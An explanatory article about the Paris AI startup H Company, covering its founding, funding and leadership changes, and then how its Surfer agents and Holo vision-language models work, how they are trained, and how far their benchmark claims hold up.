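# H Company: the Paris startup building AI agents that operate computers

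## The founding, the $220 million seed round and the changes of leadership

H Company, usually called H, is a Paris startup that builds AI agents for businesses. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions and reacts to the result of each. H specialises in computer-use agents, which operate software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. They run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including descriptions of actions such as clicking a particular button. H has released models of this kind, under the name Holo, with open weights, which means anyone can download the parameters (the numbers learned in training) and run them under a stated licence. The company was first called Holistic or Holistic AI, but it is not the London governance firm Holistic AI.

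Five people founded H, four of them from Google DeepMind. In May 2024 they announced $220 million of funding, before they had a product. None of the five works there now. Gautier Cloix, who came from the American data-analysis company Palantir, took over as chief executive in June 2025. He still held the post in December 2026 (Boero, 2026, *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran*).

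### The founders

Charles Kantor, the first chief executive, had the shortest record of the five. According to Sifted's *Revealed* (2025), a profile by a news site that covers European startups, he studied at the French engineering school CentraleSupélec from 2019 to 2021, including six months at Harvard as a research fellow, and founded Klass, a startup that used AI to monitor insect populations. Stanford then admitted him to a master's programme in computational and mathematical engineering. Sifted understands that he dropped out and returned to France at the end of 2022. Dillet (2024), in *French AI Startup H Raises $220M Seed Round*, called him a university researcher at Stanford, which seems to overstate his position there.

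Kantor could recruit, though. In 2023 he spent hours cold-calling and reached four scientists who still worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Michaël Obadia, a Paris headhunter who says he helped at this stage, told Sifted that Kantor had no interest in a $3 million seed round because it was too little to do anything with.

Laurent Sifre became chief technology officer. According to his biography on H's recruiting page, Welcome to the Jungle's *Rencontrez Laurent, Co-founder & CTO*, he spent nine years at DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), AlphaStar (which plays the video game StarCraft II) and several Google language models, including Gemini. At DeepMind he had managed Arthur Mensch, who left to co-found Mistral, the French developer of language models. Karl Tuyls had been a research director at DeepMind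 and led work on game theory and multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems learn by interacting with one another. Julien Perolat came from the same field and led that work at H. Daan Wierstra, a founding member of DeepMind, was to be chief scientist.

Accounts of Tuyls's position differ. The Decoder, a German AI news site, described him and Kantor as co-CEOs. Carl Fritjofsson of the venture capital firm Creandum gave Kantor's title as CEO and Tuyls's as "Chief Research Operations", but he also wrote in *Backing H Company* (2024) that the two led the company together. The initial shareholdings fit a partnership of equals. According to company documents that Sifted consulted, Kantor, Tuyls and Sifre each started with 27.8%, and Wierstra with 14.4%. But an investor who had dealt with H from the beginning told Sifted anonymously that Kantor was clearly the boss on the business side.

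Sources also give different founding dates. *The “H” company raises $220 million* (2024), from H's law firm Goodwin, dates the founding to the end of 2023, and Kantor's LinkedIn profile lists September 2023 as when he started H. Sifre's biography and *The next frontier of generative AI*, a portfolio page from the investor Creandum, both give 2024. Perhaps the project started in 2023 and the company formally began in 2024.

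### The seed round

H announced its $220 million seed round on 21 May 2024. A seed round is a startup's first substantial fundraising from outside investors, and it usually brings in a few million dollars. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised one of the investors, called H's round the largest seed financing in France to date (*Latham Advises FirstMark Capital on US$220 Million Seed Fundraising of H Company*, 2024). Mistral had raised €105 million in its seed round the year before.

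The American venture capital firm Accel led the round. Other financial investors were FirstMark, Creandum, Eurazeo, Elaia Partners, Motier Ventures and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Amazon, Samsung and UiPath, which sells software for automating repetitive office work, joined as industrial investors. Several billionaires also invested: Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel; the technology investor Yuri Milner; and Bernard Arnault of the luxury group LVMH, through his fund Aglaé Ventures.

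H did not disclose how much of the $220 million paid for shares. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a report republished by Advisor Perspectives, that investors had discussed providing roughly 40% as equity and the rest as convertible debt, a loan that the lender can later turn into shares. That would make about $88 million of equity and $132 million of debt. Sifted reported that up to $120 million was convertible, which leaves at least $100 million for shares. The *H Company* entry in Dealroom's funding database lists a seed investment of $80.0 million at a valuation of $370 million. This may be the equity alone, but the entry is ambiguous. If these figures are roughly right, about half of the $220 million was debt, possibly more.

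Reports also differ on UiPath's share. Bloomberg, citing a company filing, reported $32.5 million, split between equity and convertible debt, while Sifted reported $35.2 million. Somebody probably transposed two digits, and the filing is the more reliable source.

H wanted the money to expand its research team and to get the computing power and data needed for foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It had 25 engineers and scientists at the time. It had published no technical information about its software, as SiliconANGLE's *H, a new Paris-based AI startup, raises $220M from prominent investors* (2024) noted, so investors had little to judge except the people.

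H's backers said the team was reason enough to invest. One told Sifted that everybody was over-excited to be part of such a team, and another investor said that everybody expected the next Mistral. Sifre's history with Mensch encouraged that hope. A third investor, who holds no stake in H, claimed that Accel badly needed a Mistral of its own and that H turned up at the right moment. Accel did not answer Sifted's request for comment, but Bloomberg's *Billionaire-Backed French AI Startup H Loses Most Co-Founders Months After Forming* (2024) reported that H was Accel's first major deal with a developer of AI models, when many of its rivals had already made theirs. These investors all spoke anonymously in mid-2025, when they knew how the founding team had turned out, so their accounts surely reflect some hindsight. A source close to Kantor said that some other investors stayed out because they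 disliked his secrecy.

### Action models and "full-AGI"

H promised to build "action models", meaning models that carry out a task step by step, for instance by browsing the web or operating an app they weren't specially trained to use. Philippe Botteri, the Accel partner behind the investment, spoke of a large action model that would automate business tasks. H also planned consumer products, and said its models would reason, plan and collaborate better than its competitors' models.

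Kantor went further in his statement on the round, writing that H was "paving the way towards full-AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. SiliconANGLE explained it as software that performs a wide range of tasks as well as humans, while Bloomberg described it as superhuman.

H planned to get there through multi-agent AI. In his post for Creandum, Fritjofsson wrote that developers train specialised agents in particular environments, sometimes games. The agents then work together and learn from one another, which he said improves their memory and reasoning and leads them to make up fewer facts. H would apply the method to one industry at a time, and he thought it could shorten the path to general intelligence. H's presentation to investors likewise described an approach that went "beyond" language models by adding planning and memory.

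This argument has a large gap. The method's successes had come mostly in video games, as Bloomberg noted when H announced the round. Unlike the work of an accounts department, a game has fixed rules and a score, and a program can play it millions of times. Neither H nor its investors explained publicly how success in games would carry over to office work. Some of the staff may not have known either. James (2026), who writes a newsletter on French startups, recalled in *May 18, 2026. €66.5M in new funding for French companies* that employees he spoke to in the early days seemed confused about what the company was making.

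### The departures of August 2024

On Friday 23 August 2024, three months after the announcement, H posted on LinkedIn that Tuyls, Wierstra and Perolat were leaving because of "operational differences". H said everyone involved agreed that the split would give it the best chance of success, and that its investors remained fully behind it. Kantor and Sifre would lead the company. H said it had a team of 40 engineers and researchers and still planned to release models and products before the end of the year, according to *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H just three months after raising* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2024).

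Tuyls is the only one of the three whose own explanation reached the press. He told The Information, as The Decoder reported, that there had been "operational and business disagreements" among the founders, and he called the decision very difficult for all involved. The word "business", which does not appear in H's version, suggests that they disagreed about what the company should do or sell as well as how to run it. Tuyls did not elaborate and did not respond when Bloomberg asked. Botteri told Bloomberg that H's roadmap and vision had not changed.

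In early 2025, unnamed sources close to the company gave Sifted a different account, saying that the three had taken no active part in operations for months before they left. One source said that some employees had never seen them. This is easy to believe of Wierstra, whom Fritjofsson still described as "joining soon" in his post of 21 May, but harder to assess for Tuyls and Perolat. If it is also true of them, two of the scientists whose reputations had attracted the money were already inactive, or nearly so, around the time H announced it. However, the sources were close to H, which had a good reason to make the loss look small.

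Cloix said at a conference in Paris in July 2025 that the founders who left had wanted to do more theoretical research (Jones, 2025, *After founders flee hot French AI startup, new CEO wants to steady*). He was not working at H in 2024, though he said he had been in touch with its founders and investors for most of its existence. His explanation is compatible with Tuyls's "business disagreements". It would also explain why the people who left were the two specialists in multi-agent research and the chief scientist, but nobody else has confirmed it on the record.

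The immediate damage was modest. In an update that Sifted saw, an investor called the third quarter of 2024 "challenging" and expected Wierstra in particular to be hard to replace. But the investor wrote that H had "digested" the change by the fourth quarter. The investor counted 35 employees in the third quarter, fewer than the 40 in H's post. Two sources said that only two or three people had resigned over the news. LinkedIn data suggested that nine people had left over about six months, though not necessarily because of the news.

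### From Kantor to Cloix

In November 2024 H released its first product, an agent called Runner H, to a limited group of testers. Kantor also told Berthelot (2024), in *French AI startup backed by Arnault plans to raise more funds*, that H had less money than its competitors and would need to raise more, and that the next round might come "in the next few months". He said of the departures, "This is the past." By then H had 50 engineers and sales staff in Paris and London. It had also bought Mithril Security, a Paris startup that made open-source tools for building agents, in the second half of the year.

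The investor who wrote the update said H had enough cash for more than three years of spending. But Kantor wanted to raise around a billion euros so that H could own the computing infrastructure for its agents, according to sources who spoke anonymously to Sifted in mid-2025. One of them said Kantor already had offers of funding. Another said the board thought the timing was wrong, given the company's serious leadership problems.

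On 11 June 2025, about a week after H had launched its first products for the general public, the company announced that Cloix would replace Kantor. H Company's *Governance Update* (2025) does not mention a dispute. It presents the appointment as announced by Kantor and Sifre and describes the founders as people who "remain fully committed", which for Kantor meant keeping his shares. A spokesperson later told Sifted that Kantor's reasons for leaving were his own, so the disagreement over infrastructure rests only on anonymous sources. The spokesperson also said that the board and the leadership team had been talking to Cloix for months about winning large customers, which means that the board was discussing H's direction with Kantor's eventual successor while Kantor was still in charge.

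Cloix had started at the bank JPMorgan and then spent nearly ten years at Palantir, where he opened and built up the French business. H hired him to sell to large companies. Two weeks after Cloix's appointment, the chief operating officer, Mike Benchimol, also resigned. Benchimol had joined ten months earlier, just after the three founders left, and had previously held senior operations jobs at the French insurer Alan and the British payments company Checkout.com. *H Company COO steps down two weeks after new CEO appointed* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2025) reported that he wrote of an "intense and hectic year" and a wish to start afresh. He did not connect his exit with Kantor's.

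### The last founder and the missing second round

Sifre remained chief technology officer for less than a year after that. In May 2026, James reported that Sifre had left the post to head H's scientific council, a non-operational role. FW.MEDIA's *POSITIVE se refinance pour poursuivre sa consolidation européenne* (2026) dated the end of his duties at H to early 2026 and said that by September he had joined an AI research team at Microsoft in Paris. Pierre-Louis Cedoz succeeded him as chief technology officer. Cedoz's speaker biography on the conference site Sched credits him with overseeing the Holo models. FW.MEDIA, citing Sifted, cautiously reported that Cedoz has left too. If so, H lost two heads of technology within about nine months.

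People were still speculating about Kantor's next project when Sifted profiled him in July 2025. Neither Bloomberg nor Sifted named a new employer for Tuyls, Wierstra or Perolat when reporting the split.

There is no good evidence that H ever closed the further round Kantor had in mind. In late 2026 the jobs database Simplify still listed it as a seed-stage company with $220 million in total funding, and Cloix's speaker page for a 2026 conference, Sifted's *Gautier Cloix*, also mentions only the seed round. The aggregator SignalBase has an undated item about a $12.0 million Series A (the round that normally follows the seed), but it names no investor and nothing else supports it. Three years of reserves from the end of 2024 would last until about the end of 2027, but that estimate was made when H had some 35 to 50 employees. Simplify now lists between 201 and 500. If that is even roughly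 right, the seed money will run out sooner unless customers' payments cover the difference.

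## How H's agents carry out a task on a screen

In June 2025, H published *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (Andreux, Baldas Skuk et al., 2025), which describes Surfer-H, an agent that works in a web browser. The agent has three parts. The policy chooses the next action. The localizer turns a description of something on the screen, such as a button, into the coordinates to click. The validator checks a proposed answer and either accepts it or sends the agent back to work. A vision-language model runs each part. One model can do all three jobs with different prompts, or each part can have its own model. H trained a family of models, Holo1, to do all three jobs.

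### The loop

At every step, the policy receives the task, its own earlier text and actions, and the last three screenshots. It then writes a thought (reasoning about what to do next), notes on anything worth keeping from the page, and an action. Because it no longer receives older screenshots, it can use a price from ten steps ago only if it wrote it down.

The agent chooses from a short list of actions: clicking on an element, typing text into one, scrolling up or down, waiting for a page to load, refreshing the page, going to a given web address, going back, or returning an answer. To click or type, the policy describes the element in words and the localizer finds its position. The browser carries out the action, and the next step starts with a new screenshot.

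An answer goes to the validator first, with the task and the latest screenshots. The validator returns a verdict and an explanation. If it accepts the answer, the user receives it. If it rejects the answer, the explanation is added to the agent's notes and the loop continues until an answer passes or the agent runs out of time or budget.

In an invented example, the agent has to find a hotel in Ghent for the nights of 12 and 13 March, with breakfast, for at most €150 a night. The first screenshot shows the home page of a booking site. The policy writes that the search needs a destination and outputs an action, typing "Ghent" into the box at the top of the page. The localizer returns the position of the box, 410 pixels across and 220 down, and the browser clicks there and types. Over the next few steps the agent opens the calendar, selects 12 March for arrival and 14 March for departure, and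 starts the search. One hotel costs €138, so the policy notes its name and price and returns it as the answer. The validator rejects the answer because the screenshots don't show that breakfast is included. With that explanation in its notes, the agent clicks on a breakfast filter and finds another hotel at €146. It opens the hotel's page, which shows the price, dates and breakfast, and the validator accepts its new answer.

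The validator has only the screenshots to check, with no answer key. If the agent had picked the wrong month in the calendar and the last few screens didn't show the dates, the validator could have missed the mistake.

### Why the agent reads only screenshots

Many web agents read a page's code, either in full or as an accessibility tree, a shorter outline that screen readers for blind users also rely on. Surfer-H uses screenshots instead. One reason to prefer them, given in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), is that the code can be so long that it interferes with the model's decisions, whereas designers lay out the visible page to be easy to follow. Generality probably matters more to H, because an agent that needs only a picture of the screen can in principle operate any program a person can, without a connection built specially for it.

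Screenshots have drawbacks, though. The agent built by He and colleagues, which relied mainly on them, did slightly worse on a recipe site than a version that read only text, and no better on several other text-heavy sites. An agent using screenshots also has to work out exactly where to click. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose models on desktop tasks with screenshots alone. The best solved less than 6%, and trouble with coordinates was one of the main reasons. H uses a separate localizer to deal with this problem.

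### The WebVoyager experiment

Andreux and colleagues tested Surfer-H on WebVoyager, the benchmark that He and colleagues introduced along with their agent. Its 643 tasks, most of which ask for a piece of information, use 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and GitHub. H ran all 643, moving dates into the future where a task depended on them. The agent could take up to 30 steps before it had to give an answer. If the validator rejected the answer, the agent tried again, up to ten attempts in all. H graded the final answers by majority vote of three samples from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

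| Policy | Validator | Success, 1 attempt | Success, up to 10 attempts | Cost per task, up to 10 attempts | Cost per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1-7B | GPT-4o | 69.6% | 92.2% | $0.13 | $0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 75.4% | 92.0% | $0.54 | $0.59 |
| Holo1-3B | GPT-4o | 62.9% | 89.7% | $0.11 | $0.12 |
| Holo1-7B | Holo1-7B | 55.4% | 80.4% | $0.06 | $0.07 |

The last column divides the cost per task by the success rate, so the cost of each success includes the cost of failed tasks. With GPT-4o as validator, a success costs 14 cents with Holo1-7B as the policy and 59 cents with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about four times as much. Their success rates differ by only 0.2 points, or about one task out of 643. Retrying is also cheaper with Holo1-7B. Allowing up to nine more attempts adds 8 cents per task and raises the success rate by 22.6 points, which is roughly 35 cents for each additional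 success, compared with more than $2 for GPT-4.1.

H calculated the OpenAI costs from list prices but estimated Holo1's cost from the model's size. This probably doesn't change the outcome, because the total would stay below $0.26 a task even if Holo1 cost twice H's estimate.

The agent that scored 92.2% used GPT-4o as its validator, although H Company's promotional page, *The Cost-Efficient Web Agent With Open Weights*, lists the figure among the results of "fully Holo1-based agents". With Holo1-7B as the validator too, success fell to 80.4%. Andreux and colleagues call this decline significant and suggest that validation is harder than choosing actions or finding buttons, or needs a larger model. Strangely, the gap appears even with a single attempt (69.6% against 55.4%), when no rejection can have led to a retry, and they don't explain why. Perhaps a rejected answer counted as a failure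 once the agent had no attempts left, in which case Holo1 may be rejecting many correct answers. The all-Holo1 agent is still the cheapest per success, which could suit a user who can easily spot the failures.

Holo1-7B had also trained on successful runs of the same WebVoyager tasks that H used to test it. To measure the effect, H trained a version only on runs from 15,000 other tasks. It scored 87.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the Alibaba model from which H built Holo1-7B, scored 78.2% as the policy. Most of the gain from training therefore remained, and 87.7% is a better guide to performance on tasks the model hasn't practised. That score may still be too high, because H generated the other tasks to imitate WebVoyager's style on similar websites. H didn't report a run that combined both changes, using a Holo1 validator and omitting practice on the test tasks. If the drops from the two changes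 simply added up, the score would be about 76%.

Another weakness in the grading is that GPT-4o grades answers it has already accepted, because the agent keeps trying until GPT-4o accepts one. A mistake that GPT-4o tends to miss can therefore pass both checks, and a majority vote among three samples of the same model won't catch mistakes they all miss. This raises the score by an unknown amount, since H reported no check by human graders. In earlier tests by He and colleagues, an older model, GPT-4V, agreed with human graders 85.3% of the time. But Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found only 73.9% agreement when they used GPT-4o with WebVoyager's grading method, partly because it passed answers that agents had made up. Their tasks were harder than WebVoyager's, so the error here may be smaller.

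H compared its result with 87.0% for OpenAI's Operator, 83.5% for Google's Project Mariner and 89.1% for the open-source Browser Use, all taken from those developers' own reports. Andreux and colleagues acknowledge that the rivals' tests took place at other times, with slightly different websites and grading. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) describe larger differences in *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit led by a company that makes a competing agent. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as impossible and rechecked by hand only the answers that hadn't passed, a step that can only raise the score. Google had three people grade each Mariner task. It also reported 90.5% for a version of Mariner with tree search, which explores several courses of action. H left out that figure, though it seems the fairer match for an agent with ten attempts. But H kept all 643 tasks, including any that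 had become impossible, so the comparison isn't biased only in its favour. The comparison can't establish which agent was best, and the 87.7% from H's version without practice is below Browser Use's score.

WebVoyager is also fairly easy. Xue and colleagues built an agent that only ran a Google search and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. Operator scored 61% on their own benchmark of 300 tasks across 136 websites. Akkil and colleagues tightened WebVoyager's wording, replaced its easiest tasks and used human graders, and Operator scored 68.6% on that version. Surfer-H would probably score lower on such tests too.

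### Surfer 2

H's next agent, Surfer 2, came out in October 2025 and also operates desktop computers and phones. It uses an improved Surfer-H as the Navigator, which carries out actions on the screen, and adds an optional planner above it, the Orchestrator (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025). The Orchestrator's four actions are to make a plan, delegate a subtask to the Navigator, revise the plan, and answer the user. If the invented task had been to arrange the whole trip to Ghent, the Orchestrator could have delegated the hotel first and then the trains, and changed the dates if every hotel was full.

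The division also keeps each part's context manageable. The Orchestrator keeps the goal, the plan and the history of its exchanges with the Navigator, while the Navigator works on one subtask at a time. Browser sessions and programs stay open between subtasks. H found that persistent context cut the number of navigation steps by 30–40%.

The validator now works at both levels. It can send the Navigator back to work, as in Surfer-H, and its report helps the Orchestrator decide whether to accept a subtask as complete, retry it or replan. H estimates that these checks caught 15–20% of errors before they spread. Recovering from errors is especially important in long tasks, because even the best localizers miss 5–8% of screen elements. If misses were independent, an agent with a 5% miss rate would complete 20 clicks without a miss only about 36% of the time.

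H tested Surfer 2 on WebVoyager and three other benchmarks:

- WebArena, from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on privately hosted imitations of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository, and many of them require the agent to change something, for instance by posting a message.
- OSWorld, from Xie and colleagues, has 369 tasks on a desktop computer running the Ubuntu operating system, in programs such as a spreadsheet and an image editor, with scripts that check the resulting files or settings.
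- AndroidWorld, which Google researchers introduced in *AndroidWorld* (2024), has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, with programs that check the state of the device.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Several attempts | Human score | Policy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 97.1% | 100% (10 attempts) | none given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| WebArena | 69.6% | 84.9% (10 attempts) | 78.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
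| OSWorld | 60.1% | 77.0% (10 attempts) | 72.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| AndroidWorld | 87.1% | 93.1% (3 attempts) | 80.0% | o3 |

Most of the models came from other companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's o3 chose the actions, o3 ran the Orchestrator, and o3 or GPT-4.1 was the validator. H's Holo1.5 served only as the localizer. When H replaced it with UI-TARS, a competing model, the score fell by 2.4 points on WebVoyager, 3.2 on OSWorld and 5.2 on AndroidWorld. On OSWorld, about half of that difference came from using a much larger version of Holo1.5. H switched off the Orchestrator, the separate planner, for OSWorld and AndroidWorld, so it did not contribute to those two results.

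### What "exceeds human performance" means

Andreux and colleagues write that with multiple attempts Surfer 2 "exceeds human performance on all benchmarks". H counted attempts differently for its earlier agent, Surfer-H, whose own validator decided when to stop and whose final answer was the only one that counted. For Surfer 2, H ran each task several separate times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded. This measures whether the agent can complete a task at least once. A customer with ten runs would still need a way to tell which one was right, and the failed runs might already have taken harmful actions, such as sending the wrong emails.

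As far as the benchmark papers describe them, the human scores come from one attempt per task. With one attempt, Surfer 2 outscores people only on AndroidWorld. It scores 12 points below them on OSWorld and almost 9 below on WebArena. H Company's announcement of the agent, *Surfer 2* (2025), gives no human score for WebVoyager.

The people in these studies weren't experts either. Xie and colleagues used computer science students who had never used the programs in OSWorld. Zhou and colleagues had five graduate students do 170 WebArena tasks, and half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or not finishing the work or the answer. Xie and colleagues also gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own students, who succeeded on 88%, higher than Surfer 2's score with ten attempts.

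Surfer 2 failed 23% of the OSWorld tasks in all ten runs. If every task had the same 60.1% chance of success on each run, ten independent runs would have solved 1 − 0.399¹⁰ of them, or 99.99%, rather than the actual 77.0%. Andreux and colleagues conclude from the WebArena results that most failures happen because the agent gets stuck on a bad path, not because its reasoning is faulty. That seems optimistic, since ten attempts solved only about half of the WebArena tasks that one attempt missed.

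### Changes to the tests, and the bill

H altered some of the tests. For WebVoyager, it used a set of 590 tasks chosen by Magnitude, the developer of the previous record holder. This makes the comparison with Magnitude's 93.9% fairer, but the comparison with Surfer-H's 92.2% less fair. As in the earlier experiment, H used Bing for tasks that depended on Google. For WebArena, it corrected 71 tasks and replaced exact word matching with a vote by five GPT-4.1 graders. Without the corrections, the score was 67.4%, so they made little difference.

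Tuning may have mattered more. H says it did no "task-specific fine-tuning", meaning it didn't retrain any model for the tests. But it chose the models and components for each benchmark after trying alternatives, and found that small changes to a prompt's wording could move accuracy by 5–10%. Some of Surfer 2's lead could therefore come from fitting the set-up to the test.

Other agents have since overtaken H's agent on two of the four benchmarks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% on AndroidWorld under the official scoring program. On WebArena, the agent in *cotomi Act* (2026) solved 75.7% of all tasks, and 80.4% of those used to compare it with humans, without the extra sampling that raised its score further. People checked every automatic grade because the original scoring program had marked some failures as successes and some successes as failures.

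Surfer 2 remained weak at work that spans several programs. On AndroidWorld it completed 98.4% of the easy tasks, but only 52.6% of the hard ones and 37.5% of those that involved more than one app. H Company called the runs "extremely costly". Andreux and colleagues put the Orchestrator's cost at $1–5 for a complex task, compared with Surfer-H's 13 cents for a WebVoyager task. The company planned to train a new model, Holo2, to match Surfer 2's results for a fraction of the price.

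## How the Holo models are trained and what their scores show

H builds its models on existing ones instead of training them from scratch. For Holo1, it took Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on its own data. Andreux and colleagues report that H used 31.46 billion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text and images. About 51% of the tokens were used to train the model to find elements on a screen, 32% to understand complex images, and 17% to behave as an agent.

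### Holo1's training data

To teach Holo1 where to click, H collected web pages and searched their code for everything a visitor can click on, select or type into. Each training example paired a screenshot and a description with the coordinates to click. Some descriptions repeated the text on a button. Others, which H generated with leading AI models, gave a purpose such as "open user settings", so Holo1 had to learn what a gear icon is for. The collection covered 89 million clicks on 4 million pages. The finished model doesn't need a page's code, only the picture. H also built websites with calendars, tables and ambiguous icons, because existing models often failed on them.

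The image data included nearly 7 million pages on which the model had to list every interactive element, and more than 5 million examples in which it judged whether a proposed click matched an intention. Other examples contained questions about charts, tables and documents.

For the agent data, H used filtered behavioural cloning. It let its agent attempt thousands of web tasks, threw away the failed runs, and trained the model to reproduce the thoughts, notes and actions from the successful ones. In the hotel example, H would keep a run that found a suitable room and discard one that searched the wrong month. The method is simple, but it gives the model no examples labelled as failures, and the model also learns to copy any unnecessary steps in the successful runs.

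Validation data made up only 1.45% of the tokens. H took real answers from its agents, together with the screenshots, and had other companies' models write the verdicts for Holo1 to imitate. That may partly explain why success fell so much when Holo1 replaced GPT-4o as the validator, though Andreux and colleagues didn't test this.

Andreux and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had made the models more toxic. A standard test flagged 2.1% of the smaller model's responses, down from 3.7% for the Qwen original, and 1.5% of the larger model's, up from 0.5%. They concluded that the original models' safety was "well preserved", which is generous because the larger model's rate tripled, although it remained low.

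### From Holo1.5 to Holo2

| Release | Date | Sizes | Base model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1 | 3 June 2025 | 3B, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | Open weights; non-standard licence for 3B |
| Holo1.5 | 15 September 2025 | 3B, 7B, 72B | Qwen2.5-VL | Open weights |
| Holo2 | 13 November 2025 | 4B, 8B, 30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL | Apache 2.0; 30B-A3B non-commercial |
| Holo3 | 31 March 2026 | 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B | Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 for 35B-A3B; 122B-A10B through H's paid service |
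| Holo3.1 | 2 June 2026 | 0.8B, 4B, 9B, 35B-A3B | Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 |
| Holo4 | 28 September 2026 | 27B, 35B-A3B | Probably Qwen | Apache 2.0 for 35B-A3B; open weights for 27B |

The sizes are in billions of parameters. "35B-A3B" means the model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them, the active parameters, for each token, so it needs less computation to run. Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that allows commercial use. H places more restrictions on its larger models. Companies need its permission to use Holo2-30B-A3B commercially, and H released open weights only for the smaller Holo3 model.

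The first two dates come from H Company's changelog (2025). H Company's *Holo2* (2025) gives 25 June for Holo1 and 25 September for Holo1.5, but the changelog is probably more reliable because H wrote each entry at the time of release.

Holo1.5 mainly improved localization, with accuracy more than 10% higher than Holo1's. Surfer 2 used Holo1.5 only as the localizer. H wanted Holo2 to choose the actions as well.

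H trained Holo2 in two stages, according to H Company's *Holo2 4B*: supervised fine-tuning on examples, followed by online reinforcement learning. "Online" means that the model makes new attempts during training and learns from how they score. H used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

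Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries eight times to click on a small icon and hits it twice, with a reward of 1 for each hit and 0 for each miss. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. If all eight attempts hit or all miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The developer therefore needs many tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

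Holo2-30B-A3B scored 66.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small elements in professional software, compared with 26.1% for Holo1-7B. H credits GRPO for the newer model's score, but Holo2 also started from a newer and larger Qwen model, so the gain didn't come from GRPO alone. In February 2026, H Company (2026) reported 78.5% for a research model with 235 billion parameters, which can refine its estimate of an element's position over several steps.

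Holo2 fell short of Surfer 2's results, which H had hoped it would match. Holo2-30B-A3B scored 83.0% on WebVoyager, 46.3% on WebArena and 37.4% on OSWorld, 14 to 23 points below Surfer 2's single-attempt results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Holo models had improved much faster at locating buttons on the screen than at deciding which one to press.

H has a separate line of models, Holotron, with the chipmaker NVIDIA. It includes *Holotron 12B* and *Holotron 3 Nano*, whose names suggest that they start from NVIDIA's Nemotron models rather than Qwen.

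### Holo3's imitation businesses

Holo3 was much better at navigation than its predecessors. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) reported that the model with 10 billion active parameters scored 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified, a record at the time. OSWorld's maintainers released this revised version of the benchmark in July 2025 to fix faulty tasks.

H says it first used instructions from people and AI models to generate examples of navigation in particular scenarios. It then used code to extend those scenarios so that the training would also cover unexpected situations, a step it calls out-of-domain augmentation. Finally, it filtered the samples and used them for reinforcement learning. The announcement doesn't give the amounts of data or the results of leaving out any one step, so outsiders can't tell which steps mattered.

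Part of the training took place in what H calls its Synthetic Environment Factory. Coding agents receive a written specification of a business scenario and program an imitation website from scratch, such as an online shop or a customer database. They also write tasks of varying difficulty and scripts that check whether an agent has completed them. For a refund task, the script could check the shop's records for the right amount on the right order. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of automatically scored attempts, and no real business would want a half-trained agent handling its customers' orders. In a forum post, *Open beta*, H said there were thousands of environments and called them "real-world", although they came from the factory.

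H wrote its own test, the H Corporate Benchmarks, to measure how well Holo3 would do at business work. The 486 tasks cover online shops, business software, collaboration tools and work that spans several applications. In one of the hardest, the agent has to find equipment prices in a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget, and email every employee an approval or a rejection. H reported that Holo3 beat its competitors on single-application tasks, but made no such claim for tasks that span several applications.

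H built the factory to check whether Holo3's skills carry over to real business applications. The check is weak because H wrote the tests, ran most of the competing models itself, and trained Holo3 on similar imitation websites. H doesn't say in its announcement whether the benchmark's websites came from the factory or whether it kept them out of training. Holo3's gain over the original Qwen3.5 models shows that it learned something from the training. That could be a general skill at office software, or partly familiarity with how H's coding agents lay out pages and phrase tasks. A fairer test would use real software that H hadn't imitated and have somebody else run the competing models.

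H's experience with customers also suggests caution. H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026) reports that as teams put Holo3 to work, the company "repeatedly observed" that strong performance in one setting didn't necessarily carry over to another. Holo3 had trouble on phones and with agent software other than H's own.

### Where the 80.4% comes from

In July 2026, H Company's *Computer-use Agents* (2026) advertised a score of 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified, attributing it only to "Holo". The figure matches a 20 April entry for Holo3-35B-A3B, the smaller Holo3 model, in the benchmark maintainers' workbook of verified results. So the score is not for the larger Holo3 or for Holo3.1, which appears in the same post's charts. Yutori, a rival developer of computer-use agents, reproduces the workbook in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). For the matching entry, the agent had up to 100 steps per task and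 could not use an accessibility tree, run code or choose among parallel attempts.

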